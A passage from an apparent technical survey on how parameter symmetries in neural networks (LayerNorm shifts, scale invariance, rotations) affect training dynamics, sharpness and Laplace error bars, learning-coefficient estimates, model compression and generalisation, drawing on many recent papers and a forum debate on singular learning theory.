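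‖w‖ ≥ √(ηρ/2)

Li, Zhou and Xu (2026) propose in *Weight-norm Criticality* that strong weight decay pushes normalised weights below this length and so causes loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. They trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits with four strengths of decay. Stronger decay produced more pronounced spikes in networks with BatchNorm or LayerNorm, but not in the same networks without normalisation. A transformer with 187 million parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, also spiked more often as κ rose from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1. Both nonzero values are high, since 0.1 is a common choice.

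In the smaller networks, Li and colleagues compared the length of each layer's weights with a threshold based on the curvature along the gradient. After they filtered out brief crossings, spikes coincided with periods when the length was below the threshold. When they switched off weight decay for only the MLP layers in the transformer, spikes became rarer and the training loss was lower.

Growth and decay balance at a weight length above zero, but that length depends on C, which shrinks as the network fits its data and the gradients fade. Decay can then pull the length below the threshold. The large gradients during a spike would lengthen the weights again.

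### Why Adam moves weights along a shift

Plain gradient descent does not change column sums. Neither does gradient descent with momentum, because an average of gradient columns that each sum to zero also sums to zero. Adam can change them. In the softmax example, the gradient was (0.090, 0.245, −0.335) times an entry of the input, which we can take to be positive. On the first step, Adam divides each number by its absolute value, so it changes the three weights by −η, −η and +η. The column sum therefore changes by −η, even though the loss does not depend on it.

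Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, showed that this produces a lasting drift in language models. The average squared gradient for a token is roughly proportional to how often the token occurs, so Adam enlarges the updates for rare tokens relative to those for common ones. They trained GPT-2 models with 125 to 760 million parameters and divided the length of the mean token vector by the average length of a token vector. This ratio was between 0.63 and 0.82 with Adam, and between 0.01 and 0.03 when they made all tokens share one average squared gradient.

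The change also lowered the smallest model's test loss from 3.03 to 2.97 after 20 billion tokens, but had little or no benefit in some shorter runs. This improvement is consistent with the symmetry because GPT-2's tied table also embeds the input, so shifting it alone is not a flat direction, and because the modified optimiser also changes the relative step sizes of the tokens.

The drift can also matter in models with untied embeddings, even though its direction is exactly flat in exact arithmetic. Computers often store activations in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps about two or three significant digits. Between 512 and 1,024, it can represent only multiples of 4. Adding 1,000 to each of the scores (1, 2, 3) and rounding gives (1000, 1000, 1004), which softmax turns into (0.018, 0.018, 0.965). Without rounding, the result would be (0.090, 0.245, 0.665).

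Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, found that such rounding can make training diverge after it has seemed stable for a long time. They trained models with 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens, using five random seeds. The loss diverged earliest when the output layer used bfloat16 throughout, and later when it used a mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. With 32-bit numbers the loss stayed stable, although the scores still kept growing. Using gradient descent with momentum for the output layer alone prevented the divergence in mixed precision.

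Subtracting the mean token vector after every step also worked. These runs did not use weight decay, so in exact arithmetic the subtraction would change neither the predictions nor the gradients. Its success is therefore good evidence that movement along the flat direction, combined with rounding, caused the failures. Chen and colleagues used unusually high learning rates to provoke the failures, so it is less clear how often they happen in ordinary training.

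Adam also removes most conserved quantities of layers that compensate for each other. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) found none for two-layer linear networks or attention layers under a continuous version of Adam, except when every dimension is one.

### One point on the orbit or the whole orbit?

Every point on an orbit has the same loss on the data, so the initial weights, step size, optimiser and weight decay determine where on the orbit training ends up. A Bayesian posterior instead spreads along the orbit according to the prior.

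Suppose the 3 × 2 matrix before a LayerNorm has a Gaussian prior. The posterior distribution of each column mean is then the same Gaussian as its prior. Plain gradient descent keeps each column mean at its initial value, so many runs with initial weights drawn from the prior would together reproduce that Gaussian, but a single run gives only one value for each mean. With weight decay, the column means approach zero in every run.

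The posterior keeps the prior's whole range of weight lengths, whereas training with weight decay tends towards the balanced length. This difference is clearest in Sadrtdinov and colleagues' idealised model, where the gradient noise is equally strong in all directions. The direction of the weights then follows a probability density proportional to e^(−L/T), where L is the loss and the temperature T depends on the noise, η and κ. This density has the form of a Bayesian posterior on the sphere, but the radius has a single value. In real networks the noise is uneven, so a different function replaces L in the density.

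The local learning coefficient is the same at every point on an orbit, because an exact symmetry maps the neighbourhood of one point onto the neighbourhood of another with the same losses. But how far ordinary training moves along a direction is not a reliable measure of how flat it is. The loss is exactly flat along a column shift, yet plain gradient descent doesn't move along it at all, because mini-batch noise has no component in that direction. SGLD adds separate noise to every weight, so it does move randomly along the shift.

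Weight decay can still lower the learning coefficient by moving the weights off their orbit. Ziyin (2024), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, studied reflections, such as flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of a tanh neuron. Strong enough weight decay favours the point the reflection leaves unchanged, where all these weights are zero, and large gradient noise can have the same effect. The neuron then contributes nothing to the output, and a small change to any one of its weights makes no difference.

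## Which measurements go wrong when these symmetries are ignored?

Several common measurements give different results at different points on the same orbit. Settings such as the learning rate and weight decay influence where on the orbit training ends, so these measurements partly reflect those settings, not just the function the network has learned.

### Curvature depends on the length of the weights

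Sharpness is how much a network's loss rises when its weights change a little, and many researchers have tried to use it to predict how well the network will do on new data. One version adds random noise to the weights and takes the average rise. Another searches for the small change that raises the loss most. Near a minimum, the average rise depends on the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, and the largest rise depends on the largest eigenvalue.

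Both versions of sharpness depend on the length of any weight vector w that a normalisation layer makes scale-invariant, because the curvature is proportional to 1/‖w‖². Multiplying the weights by 10 therefore divides their Hessian by 100. For example, a perpendicular change of length 0.1 turns the weight vector (3, 4) by 0.02 radians but turns (30, 40) by only 0.002. Near a minimum the loss rises with the square of the angle, so the longer vector looks a hundred times flatter although it computes the same function. *A Universal Class of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms* (2024) gives the corresponding rule for any symmetry that acts linearly on the weights.

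Weight decay alone can produce such a difference. When growth and decay balance, the squared length of the weights is proportional to √(η/κ). If two runs reach the same weight direction but one uses a hundred times more decay, that run's measured curvature is ten times larger.

ReLU networks have a similar problem because scaling up a neuron's incoming weights can be offset by scaling down its outgoing weights. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) notes that this rescaling has undermined Hessian-based measures of flatness.

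A common fix is adaptive sharpness, which lets each weight change in proportion to its own size. This cancels the effect of any rescaling, but it makes the result depend on mean shifts, which leave ordinary sharpness unchanged. Suppose a neuron after a LayerNorm has weights (4, 0, 1). Adding 5 to each gives (9, 5, 6) and doesn't change the neuron's output. But adaptive sharpness keeps the middle weight fixed when it is 0 and lets it vary when it is 5.

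A more general fix is to treat each orbit as a single point and measure curvature in the resulting quotient space. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) argues that only curvature in this space is meaningful, and that flat directions which disappear there are not evidence that a function is simple or robust.

*Hide & Seek* (Da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) introduces a sharpness measure for transformers. It mainly removes the symmetry between matrices in an attention head, such as the queries and keys, and uses adaptive sharpness for the other layers. The size of a weight change does not depend on where the weights lie along their symmetry orbit. The change follows a geodesic, the equivalent of a straight line in the quotient space. Keeping only the first-order part of this path gives adaptive sharpness.

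Da Silva and colleagues compared this geodesic sharpness with the generalisation gap, which is the difference between test and training error. The table shows the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if sharper models always have the larger gap and −1 if they always have the smaller one. Geodesic sharpness has two values because the team tried two ways of measuring length.

| Models | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic sharpness |
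|---|---|---|
| 50 small diagonal networks | −0.68 | −0.83 and −0.86 |
| 72 image classifiers fine-tuned on ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 and −0.70 |
| 35 BERT language models fine-tuned on MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28 and 0.38 |

Correcting for the symmetry strengthened the correlation between sharpness and generalisation every time, so ignoring the symmetry had masked part of it. But the sign of the correlation differs between tasks. The flattest language models generalised best, while among image classifiers the sharpest did. Da Silva and colleagues can't explain the difference and say it limits the measure's use for prediction.

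### Error bars from the Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation replaces a Bayesian posterior with a Gaussian centred on a minimum of the loss. The curvature at the minimum determines the Gaussian's width, which is used to calculate error bars for the predictions and to estimate the log evidence (minus the free energy). The linearised version first replaces the network with a linear function of its weights, using its derivatives at the trained weights.

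Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning*, prove that the loss with a Gaussian prior has no minimum if the network has a scale-invariant group of weights. A prior of strength α adds α times the squared length of the weights to the loss. As with weight decay, shrinking the scale-invariant weights always lowers this penalty without changing the predictions. The minimum can't be at length zero either, because the normalisation layer's output is undefined there without the small constant ε in its denominator.

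The error bars then depend on an arbitrary length. Suppose that a prediction depends on the weights through a single direction, with derivative j and curvature h. The variance of the prediction is j²/(h + α). If someone multiplies the scale-invariant weights by k, the derivative becomes j/k and the curvature h/k², so the variance becomes

(j/k)² / (h/k² + α) = j² / (h + k²α)

When j, h and α all equal 1, the standard deviation is 0.71. Multiplying the weights by 10 reduces it to 0.10, although the network makes the same predictions.

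Dividing α by k² would restore the original error bars. The usual method adjusts α by choosing the value that gives the largest evidence, but if all layers share one α, lowering it also weakens the prior on weights whose length hasn't changed. Antorán and colleagues therefore recommend a separate prior strength for each normalised group, and prove that this makes the error bars independent of k. In a 2,600-parameter network with LayerNorm, changing k visibly changed the error bars under a shared prior strength but had no effect with separate ones.

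The number of groups depends on where the normalisation layers are. In a network with BatchNorm after every layer, each layer is its own group. If BatchNorm comes before each layer in a residual network, all the weights except those of the output layer form a single group. Similarly, the matrices that write to GPT-2's residual stream share one scale.

Separate priors don't create the missing minimum. For that, Antorán and colleagues use the linearised network, whose loss plus penalty is convex and does have a minimum. They find this minimum and use it to choose the prior strengths, while the predictions still come from the original network. With a single α, the log evidence is then, up to a constant,

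−½ [α‖θ‖² + log(1 + h₁/α) + log(1 + h₂/α) + …]

where θ is the minimum and the hᵢ are the Hessian's eigenvalues. A flat direction has hᵢ = 0 and adds log 1 = 0. A curved direction has an hᵢ proportional to the number of examples n, so for large n it costs ½ log n, as in the free energy. The first term is also free of the symmetry, because moving the linear model's weights along a flat direction changes only the penalty, and the minimum has no component in that direction.

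The next table gives the average test loss with each remedy, where lower is better. All the methods make the same mean predictions for a given network, so their losses differ only because their error bars differ.

| Network | Trained weights, shared prior | Trained weights, separate priors | Linear model's minimum, shared prior | Linear model's minimum, separate priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 0.310 | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
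| Small ResNet | 0.252 | 0.236 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| U-Net, which reconstructs images | −1.164 | −1.703 | −1.793 | −2.240 |
| ResNet-50 with BatchNorm | 0.570 | 0.567 | 0.190 | 0.194 |

Using the right minimum made a large difference in all four networks. Separate priors helped the U-Net a lot, but added almost nothing for the classifiers once the minimum was right. Separate priors also lowered the loss of a ResNet-50 without normalisation layers from 0.249 to 0.193, even though that network has no scale symmetry to correct. The experiments therefore support the new minimum more strongly than the separate priors, whose main support is the proof.

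As training went on, the error bars from the trained weights moved further from those of the linear model's minimum, even in a network without normalisation. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (Antorán Cabiscol, 2024) later extended linearised Laplace to a ResNet-50 trained on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet.

### Sampling along an orbit

SGLD estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) should be safer, because the LLC is the same everywhere on an orbit. The estimates can still vary, though, because moving along the orbit can change the curvature in directions that affect the loss, and SGLD explores those directions for a limited number of steps.

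*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses nβ = 30, a step size of ε = 0.00005 and a pull of γ = 0.01, and runs each chain for 4,000 steps, discarding the first 2,500. With these settings, a direction with curvature 10 contributes the correct 0.50 to the estimate. Multiplying scale-invariant weights by 10 lowers the curvature to 0.1. The samples then spread too slowly to reach their full range within 4,000 steps, so the same direction contributes only 0.19.

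A longer chain would fix this only if the pull is weak. With γ = 3, even an infinitely long chain would give 0.25 for the longer weights and 0.495 for the original ones. The pull acts like a Gaussian prior centred on the trained weights, so the remedy resembles using separate priors for the Laplace approximation. For the weights that are ten times longer, multiplying ε by 100 and dividing γ by 100 makes the samples exactly ten times the original ones, which gives the same estimate.

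Cai recommends repeating the estimate at several localisation radii, which set how far samples can move from the trained weights. Comparing radii can reveal nearly flat directions, because their contribution grows with the radius. A longer chain at one radius only shows whether the estimate for that radius is stable.

Layers that compensate for each other cause a different problem, because the curvature of the loss changes along their orbit and can make a sampler diverge. Suppose the loss is ½(uv − 1)², so the best weights lie on the curve uv = 1. The curvature across this curve is u² + v², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). A step size that works near (1, 1) can therefore be too large near (10, 0.1). Queries and keys can cause the same problem. Column shifts before a LayerNorm don't, because the Hessian is the same at every point of their orbit.

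Lau and colleagues met this problem when they rescaled the layers of a ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude. Plain SGLD needed impractically small steps. They multiplied the gradient and the pull by a fixed matrix that adjusts the step for each weight, and the estimated LLC then stayed the same to within sampling error. (Strictly, the noise needs a matching adjustment for the samples to follow the intended distribution, but their printed formula leaves it unchanged.)

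One can also remove the flat directions before sampling. For the 3 × 2 matrix before a LayerNorm, subtracting each column's last entry from the whole column makes the last row zero without changing the output. Fixing that row at zero and holding the overall length of the other two rows constant leaves three free parameters, and the loss is curved in all of them. The learning coefficient is still 3/2, because the removed directions contributed nothing, but the sampler has half as many dimensions to explore. In Chun's unreliable run with a LayerNorm after the layer, six of the 20 weight directions were flat, so it would be a good test case.

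In an attention head of width h, freezing an invertible h × h block of the query matrix removes exactly the h² directions that the keys can compensate for. Freezing the whole query matrix would remove too many directions, because some changes to it affect the scores.

Removing the symmetry is not always enough. Varadarajan and colleagues derive exact values for an attention head without biases, including when the best query-key product has a lower rank than the head allows. Their formula gives the following values for a head with 768 inputs and width 64, the same size as a GPT-2 head. The values for rank 32 hold at a balanced solution where the unused parts of the query and key matrices are zero.

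| | Full rank, 64 | Rank 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the parameter count | 49,152 | 49,152 |
| After subtracting h²/2 for the symmetry | 47,104 | 47,104 |
| Half the rank of the Hessian | 47,104 | 24,064 |
| Exact learning coefficient | 47,104 | 35,712 |

At full rank, subtracting the symmetry gives the exact answer. At rank 32, it gives a value far too high and the Hessian gives one far too low, because many directions have no curvature but still raise the loss at fourth order. Varadarajan and colleagues suggest testing SGLD against these exact values but haven't done so.

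### Bits that record a position on the orbit

A file that stores every weight with 16 bits also records the network's position on its orbit. If C weight settings compute the same function and the code treats them as equally likely, specifying one of them takes log₂ C more bits than specifying the function. For the layer of three tanh neurons with 48 equivalent settings, that is 5.6 bits. A flat direction adds about as many unnecessary bits as the file uses for one weight, or about 16 here.

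The free energy doesn't include this waste. It is the length, once converted to bits, of an ideal message that describes the data using the model. The message needs to specify the weights only as precisely as the data require, which takes about ½ log n nats for each curved direction (6.6 bits for 10,000 examples) and none for a flat one. *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (2025) connects this to a 1993 argument by Hinton and van Camp, now known as bits-back coding.

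He, Flamich and Hernández-Lobato (2024), in *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs*, use bits-back coding to make language models smaller. If the choice of rotation doesn't matter, it can carry other data:

1. The sender rotates the weights to a standard orientation, which doesn't change the model's output.
2. The sender removes some bits from the end of the file written so far and uses them to pick a rotation.
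3. The sender applies this rotation to a weight matrix and writes the result to the file.
4. The receiver reads the rotated matrix, works out which rotation returns it to the standard orientation, and converts that rotation back into the missing bits.

A rotation in D dimensions can hold D(D − 1)/2 numbers. The only extra storage needed is D bits to record the sign of each axis, which the standard orientation doesn't determine.

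He and colleagues applied the method to OPT and Llama-2 models that SliceGPT had already compressed. With 20% of the coordinates deleted, Llama-2 7B was 9.4% smaller than the original, and bits-back coding raised this to 14.1%. With 30% deleted, the saving rose from 21.5% to 25.1%. Across all the models, the method saved a further 3% to 5% of the original size. (*Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* gives a saving of up to 5% to 7%, which is more than the original paper reports.)

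They predicted a saving of about 10% and attribute the gap to the embedding and output matrices, which their estimate left out. A larger cause is probably that the estimate treats each MLP matrix as D × D, when in OPT these matrices are four times as large. Correcting for this alone lowers the predicted saving to about 5% of the original size when 20% of the coordinates are deleted.

The saving also depends on SliceGPT. An ordinary transformer has one rotation for the whole residual stream, but the matrices that SliceGPT inserts into the residual connections allow two separate rotations per block. Those matrices take up space, and bits-back coding recovers about half of that space. An unmodified model has much less space to save. GPT-2's 1.35 million known flat directions take up 2.7 of its 248 megabytes at 16 bits per weight.

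The receiver calculates the rotation from 16-bit numbers, so rounding makes some of the recovered weights slightly wrong. A few have large errors, and He and colleagues store corrections for those. With these corrections, the perplexity of Llama-2 7B with 20% of the coordinates deleted was 6.98, compared with 6.86 before bits-back coding. Models that store each weight in only a few bits would be harder to compress this way, because their rounding errors are much larger.

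## Does lower complexity from symmetry make a network generalise better?

A network generalises well if it predicts accurately on new data, and simpler models often do this better. LayerNorm lowers the learning coefficient λ, a measure of model complexity, but whether this improves generalisation depends on why λ is lower. λ is less than half the parameter count because some of the weights are redundant, and this redundancy has no effect on a Bayesian model's predictions. In the layer after the norm, λ is also lower than it would be with RMSNorm, because LayerNorm removes one direction from that layer's input. Removing that direction can help or hurt generalisation, depending on whether the network needed it.

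### Integrating out a redundant weight

As shown earlier, a weight v that doesn't affect a model's predictions adds nothing to the free energy. If u stands for the other weights and φ(u, v) is the prior, the probability of the data D is

p(D) = ∫∫ φ(u, v) p(D|u) dv du = ∫ φ(u) p(D|u) du

where φ(u) is the prior on u alone, after integrating over v. The last expression is also the probability of D under a smaller model that has no v and uses φ(u) as its prior. The two models therefore give every data set the same probability. They also make the same predictions, because a Bayesian prediction for a new example x is the ratio p(D, x)/p(D). Removing v makes generalisation neither better nor worse, however much data there is.

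For example, if two inputs always sum to zero, a neuron computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (w₁ − w₂)x₁. If the two weights have independent normal priors with variance one, their difference has variance two, so the neuron is the same Bayesian model as one with a single weight and a prior variance of two. If the single weight had a prior variance of one instead, the free energy would differ by a constant, which is 0.35 nats if the best weight is zero.

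At 10,000 examples, the penalty in the ordinary Bayesian information criterion is 9.2 nats for the two-weight neuron and 4.6 for the one-weight neuron. Replacing the parameter count with 2λ makes the penalty 4.6 nats for both. The lower λ therefore corrects an overcount and gives the larger model no advantage over the smaller one. Zhao and colleagues describe the same step geometrically, as keeping one point from each orbit, which leaves a smaller parameter space that contains the same functions.

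Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026) construct such a smaller model for LayerNorm in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*. Like Jiang and colleagues, they centre the weight matrix before the norm by subtracting each column's mean from that column, and then replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm. They prove that training is equivalent too, as long as nothing between the matrix and the norm changes the zero mean of the layer's output.

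Jiang and colleagues' method covers only pre-norm transformers. Guo and colleagues wrote an algorithm that checks, for any network, whether everything that feeds a LayerNorm can be centred. It could replace every LayerNorm in GPT-2, BERT and four other families of models. The language models they timed ran 2% to 12% faster and gave identical outputs.

### Losing one input

RMSNorm without centred weights can compute functions that LayerNorm can't, because it keeps the mean. Linear regression can illustrate the effect of losing an input. Let y depend on d independent inputs with variance one, plus noise with variance one. A model that uses all d inputs has a learning coefficient λ of d/2. *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* cites Watanabe's result that a Bayesian model's expected excess loss on a new example approaches λ/n as the number of training examples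 n grows. Here that is d/(2n), if the model can represent the true relationship.

Removing one input, whose true weight is a, lowers λ by one half, which reduces the expected loss per new example by 1/(2n). But the model can no longer predict that input's contribution to y, which increases the loss by about a²/2. Removing the input therefore helps only if a² is less than 1/n. With 10,000 training examples, the reduction is 0.00005 nats, and removal helps only if the true weight is between −0.01 and 0.01. If the true weight is 0.1, the increase is about a hundred times the reduction.

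The free energy has a different break-even point because it adds up the prediction errors from the first example to the last, and the sum λ/1 + λ/2 + … + λ/n is roughly λ log n. Apart from constants, the model without the input has the lower free energy if a² is less than (log n)/n, which means a weight below about 0.03 for 10,000 examples. If the weight is 0.02, selecting the model with the lower free energy removes the input, even though the larger model would predict the next example slightly better.

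A LayerNorm applied directly to an image's pixels would remove the average brightness, which might matter for the task. In a hidden layer, LayerNorm reduces the layer's capacity by one dimension, but this is less serious because earlier layers can store information such as brightness elsewhere, for instance in the difference between two neurons.

In a pre-norm transformer with LayerNorm, the residual stream has one fewer usable dimension than its width, so SliceGPT can delete one dimension without changing the output. Unless its embeddings are tied, a LayerNorm transformer of width 768 can compute only what an RMSNorm transformer of width 767 can.

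The effect on generalisation should be tiny. In GPT-2 small, the shifts that LayerNorm cancels lower the upper limit on λ by 55,820. If λ itself fell by that much and the λ/n formula held, the loss after training on 10 billion tokens would be 0.0000056 nats per token lower, compared with a total loss of about 3 nats per token.

### Why these symmetries favour no solution

Even a symmetry that adds nothing to a model's predictions might seem to steer it towards simpler solutions. In singular learning theory, the posterior probability near a solution depends on its loss and its own learning coefficient, λ. If solutions A and B fit n training examples equally well, the probability near A is roughly n^(λ_B − λ_A) times that near B. With 10,000 examples, A is about 10,000 times more probable if its λ is lower by one.

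A column shift before a LayerNorm is flat at every weight setting. It lowers λ by one half at A and by one half at B, so the difference between them stays the same. For the same reason, it cancels when someone compares the local learning coefficient (LLC) of two training checkpoints, so a change in the LLC must come from something else. (The cancellation can fail at special weights, such as those of a neuron that is always off.)

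When some solutions are more degenerate than others, the posterior can favour them. In an attention head of GPT-2's size, λ is 47,104 if the best query-key product has full rank and 35,712 at a balanced solution of rank 32. With a million examples, the free energy formula implies that the posterior would favour the rank-32 solution even if its loss were up to 0.16 nats per example higher. Bushnaq and colleagues look for this kind of degeneracy, such as activations that span only a few dimensions, because they expect more degenerate solutions to generalise further.

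*Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives another way to tell which symmetries can favour simple solutions. The test is whether a symmetry has a symmetric state, which is a weight setting that the symmetry leaves unchanged.

| Symmetry | Example | Symmetric state |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | Weights before a softmax | None |
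| Scaling | Weights before a BatchNorm | None |
| Swapping neurons | Hidden layer | Identical neurons |
| Sign flip | tanh neuron | All its weights are zero |
| Compensating change to two matrices | Queries and keys | Low-rank matrices |

Swapping two neurons leaves a network's weights unchanged only if the neurons are identical. Two identical neurons can do no more than one, so a network in that state is simpler than its size suggests. Swap symmetry can therefore lead to simpler solutions, even though it generally creates no flat direction. The shifts and scalings that normalisation cancels create flat directions everywhere, but they don't lead to simpler solutions, because a shift changes every weight setting and a scaling leaves only zero unchanged, where the norm's output is undefined without ε.

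Ziyin and colleagues report that networks of different sizes end up with similar degrees of symmetry when they learn the same task. They also report that the degree of symmetry in a given network varies with the difficulty of the task. They offer these results as support for the hypothesis that symmetry adapts a network's complexity to its task, but don't claim to have proved it in general.

### Can redundancy explain generalisation at all?

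In the online forum post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) raised a broader version of this question by asking why a network with 500,000 parameters can learn from 50,000 handwritten digits and then recognise new ones. Redundant parameters reduce the number of functions the network can express, but Skalse argued that the reduction is far too small to explain this. The same network can often fit both the training digits with correct labels and the test digits with random labels. It can therefore express many functions that fit the training data but fail on new data, so something other than redundant parameters must make training avoid them.

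The count for GPT-2 is consistent with this. LayerNorm's shifts equal 0.09% of its parameter count, and all its known flat directions together equal 1.1%, so subtracting them all still leaves a very large model.

Daniel Murfet, who works on singular learning theory, replied that there are two separate questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, when the classical criterion penalises every parameter. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering this, although it assumes Bayesian learning and very large amounts of data. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on real data, and Murfet agreed that the theory is far from explaining that. Skalse replied that this second gap was exactly the criticism.

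Murfet still sees progress on the question about neural networks. For a network drawn at random from the posterior, the expected loss on new data is approximately

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

where L₀ is roughly the loss of the solution and ν, the singular fluctuation, is a second quantity from the theory. One can then ask why networks trained on natural data have low values of all three. Skalse accepted that this is a useful reduction but considers it more promising to study which functions a random choice of weights tends to produce.

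Skalse also objected that the theory ignores how weights map to functions. Foré disagreed, correctly noting that λ depends on that map as well as on the prior and the data. But a low λ doesn't guarantee a simple function. Murfet and Skalse agreed that one could design a model in which a complicated function has a low λ.

Skalse's own example is a model for polynomials up to x⁴. It has 15 parameters, and the five coefficients are products of one, two, three, four and five of them respectively. Skalse argued that this redundancy biases the model towards x⁴ over simpler functions. One respondent called the example pathological because its symmetries are the same at every parameter setting, while the interesting symmetries of neural networks exist only at some settings.

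The formulas for λ support that reply. A product of separate parameters contributes one half to λ whether its target is zero or not, as in the network with output uvx. If the data determine all five coefficients, λ is therefore 5/2 for every polynomial in the model, and only the multiplicity differs. If the coefficient of x⁴ is a single parameter and the constant term is a product of five, the multiplicity is 11 for the function x⁴ and 7 for a constant function. With 10,000 examples, this lowers the free energy of x⁴ by 8.9 nats relative to the constant. The model therefore has the bias that Skalse describes, but the bias comes from the multiplicity rather than from λ.

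Another participant gave an example where λ does favour simplicity. Suppose a network with three hidden neurons generated the data, and a network with four is learning from it. The learner can set its spare neuron's outgoing weights to zero, and the incoming weights can then take any value. It would not have this freedom if the data required all four neurons. Simpler targets therefore have a lower λ, and a Bayesian learner needs less data to learn them. Skalse objected that this helps only if small networks describe the real world well, and the participant agreed that the argument assumes this. LayerNorm's shifts do not favour simpler targets, because the loss is equally flat along them whether the target needs three neurons or four.

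### Attention sinks and grokking

Chun suggested two ways in which LayerNorm's lower λ might show up in practice. One concerns attention sinks, which are tokens, often the first in a text, that receive a large share of the attention although they carry little information. LayerNorm lowers the λ of the value matrix W_V by m/2, and Chun thought this might push W_V towards the low-rank solutions associated with sinks. In preliminary experiments with a small attention-only transformer, *The Geometric Cost of Normalization* found no significant difference between LayerNorm and RMSNorm.

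We would expect this if the reduction is the same for low-rank and high-rank matrices. But the evidence is weak, because such a small model may not show sinks clearly with either norm. Chun leaves open whether larger models would differ.

The other suggestion is about grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later, often suddenly, starts to do well on new data. Chun proposes that LayerNorm removes degrees of freedom that memorisation would use, so grokking might happen sooner than with RMSNorm, but did not test this.

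One difficulty with the proposal is that redundant weight changes don't affect the output, so they can't store a memorised example. Only the lost input direction could make memorising harder, and it is one of hundreds in a typical layer. LayerNorm might still affect when grokking happens by changing how training proceeds, but that would not be an effect of λ. One could distinguish these explanations by adding a third network that uses RMSNorm with centred weights, since it can compute the same functions as the LayerNorm network.

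### Direct comparisons of the two norms

If lower complexity helps, the benefit should be easiest to see when a network has far more parameters than data. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, Verma (2026) trained GPT-2-style models with 64 million parameters on between 1 and 118 million tokens of Wikipedia text. With 1 million tokens, the LayerNorm model memorised its training data. Its training loss fell to 0.12, while its loss on held-out text was 9.38. RMSNorm's held-out loss was within 0.7% of LayerNorm's in every setting Verma compared.

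The same experiment could detect a strong effect on overfitting. Replacing LayerNorm with Dynamic Tanh, which limits the size of activations instead of normalising them, lowered the held-out loss by 27% with 1 million tokens and raised it by 19% with 118 million. But the experiment could not detect an effect as small as the theory predicts. In a model of this shape, LayerNorm cancels the effect of about 74,000 independent shifts in the weights, so λ/n would differ by about 0.0003 nats at 118 million tokens, far less than the 0.025 nats that a 0.7% difference represents.

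Other comparisons also show little difference, or favour RMSNorm. *Peri-LN* (2025) swapped the norms in a transformer with 400 million parameters and found no notable change in performance. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) trained models on logic problems and tested them on problems from a different distribution. In three of four pairs, the scores with the two norms differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. In the fourth, where the models had MLP layers and answered without writing out their reasoning, RMSNorm reached 92.5% and LayerNorm 79.9%.

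*Don't Pay Attention* (2025) compared RMSNorm and LayerNorm in Avey, a language model that doesn't use attention. With 153 million parameters and 10 billion training tokens, perplexity was 28.02 with RMSNorm and 30.93 with LayerNorm. The difference is 0.10 nats per token, much more than one would expect from losing a single dimension, so the choice of norm probably affected how well the model trained.

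Guo and colleagues' experiments offer a more useful comparison because they include RMSNorm with centred weights, which can represent the same functions as LayerNorm wherever the conversion is exact. The two versions can still learn different weights, because dropout randomly sets some activations to zero during training and so disturbs their zero mean.

| Test | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | RMSNorm with centred weights |
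|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier on ImageNet-100, accuracy | 57.27% | 57.08% | 57.77% |
| Image classifier on ImageNet-100, loss | 3.352 | 3.350 | 3.232 |
| GPT-3 Medium after fine-tuning, loss | 0.2553 | 0.2526 | 0.2430 |

In the fine-tuned language model, LayerNorm and the centred version, which have the same functions, differ by 0.012, while LayerNorm and ordinary RMSNorm differ by only 0.003. The image classifier shows the same pattern in accuracy and loss. Complexity can't explain the larger difference, because LayerNorm and the centred version should be equally complex. Differences in training, or chance, are more likely causes.

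In Guo and colleagues' small translation model, LayerNorm did better than ordinary RMSNorm, and centred RMSNorm came between them. LayerNorm also kept the size of the activations in a narrower range in their fully connected networks trained on images. If centring does help in some networks, it may do so by making training steadier.

*Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025) shows that with random initial weights, the mean across a layer is zero, so LayerNorm and RMSNorm give the same output at the start of training. The networks can differ later only if training produces a nonzero mean, which only LayerNorm removes.
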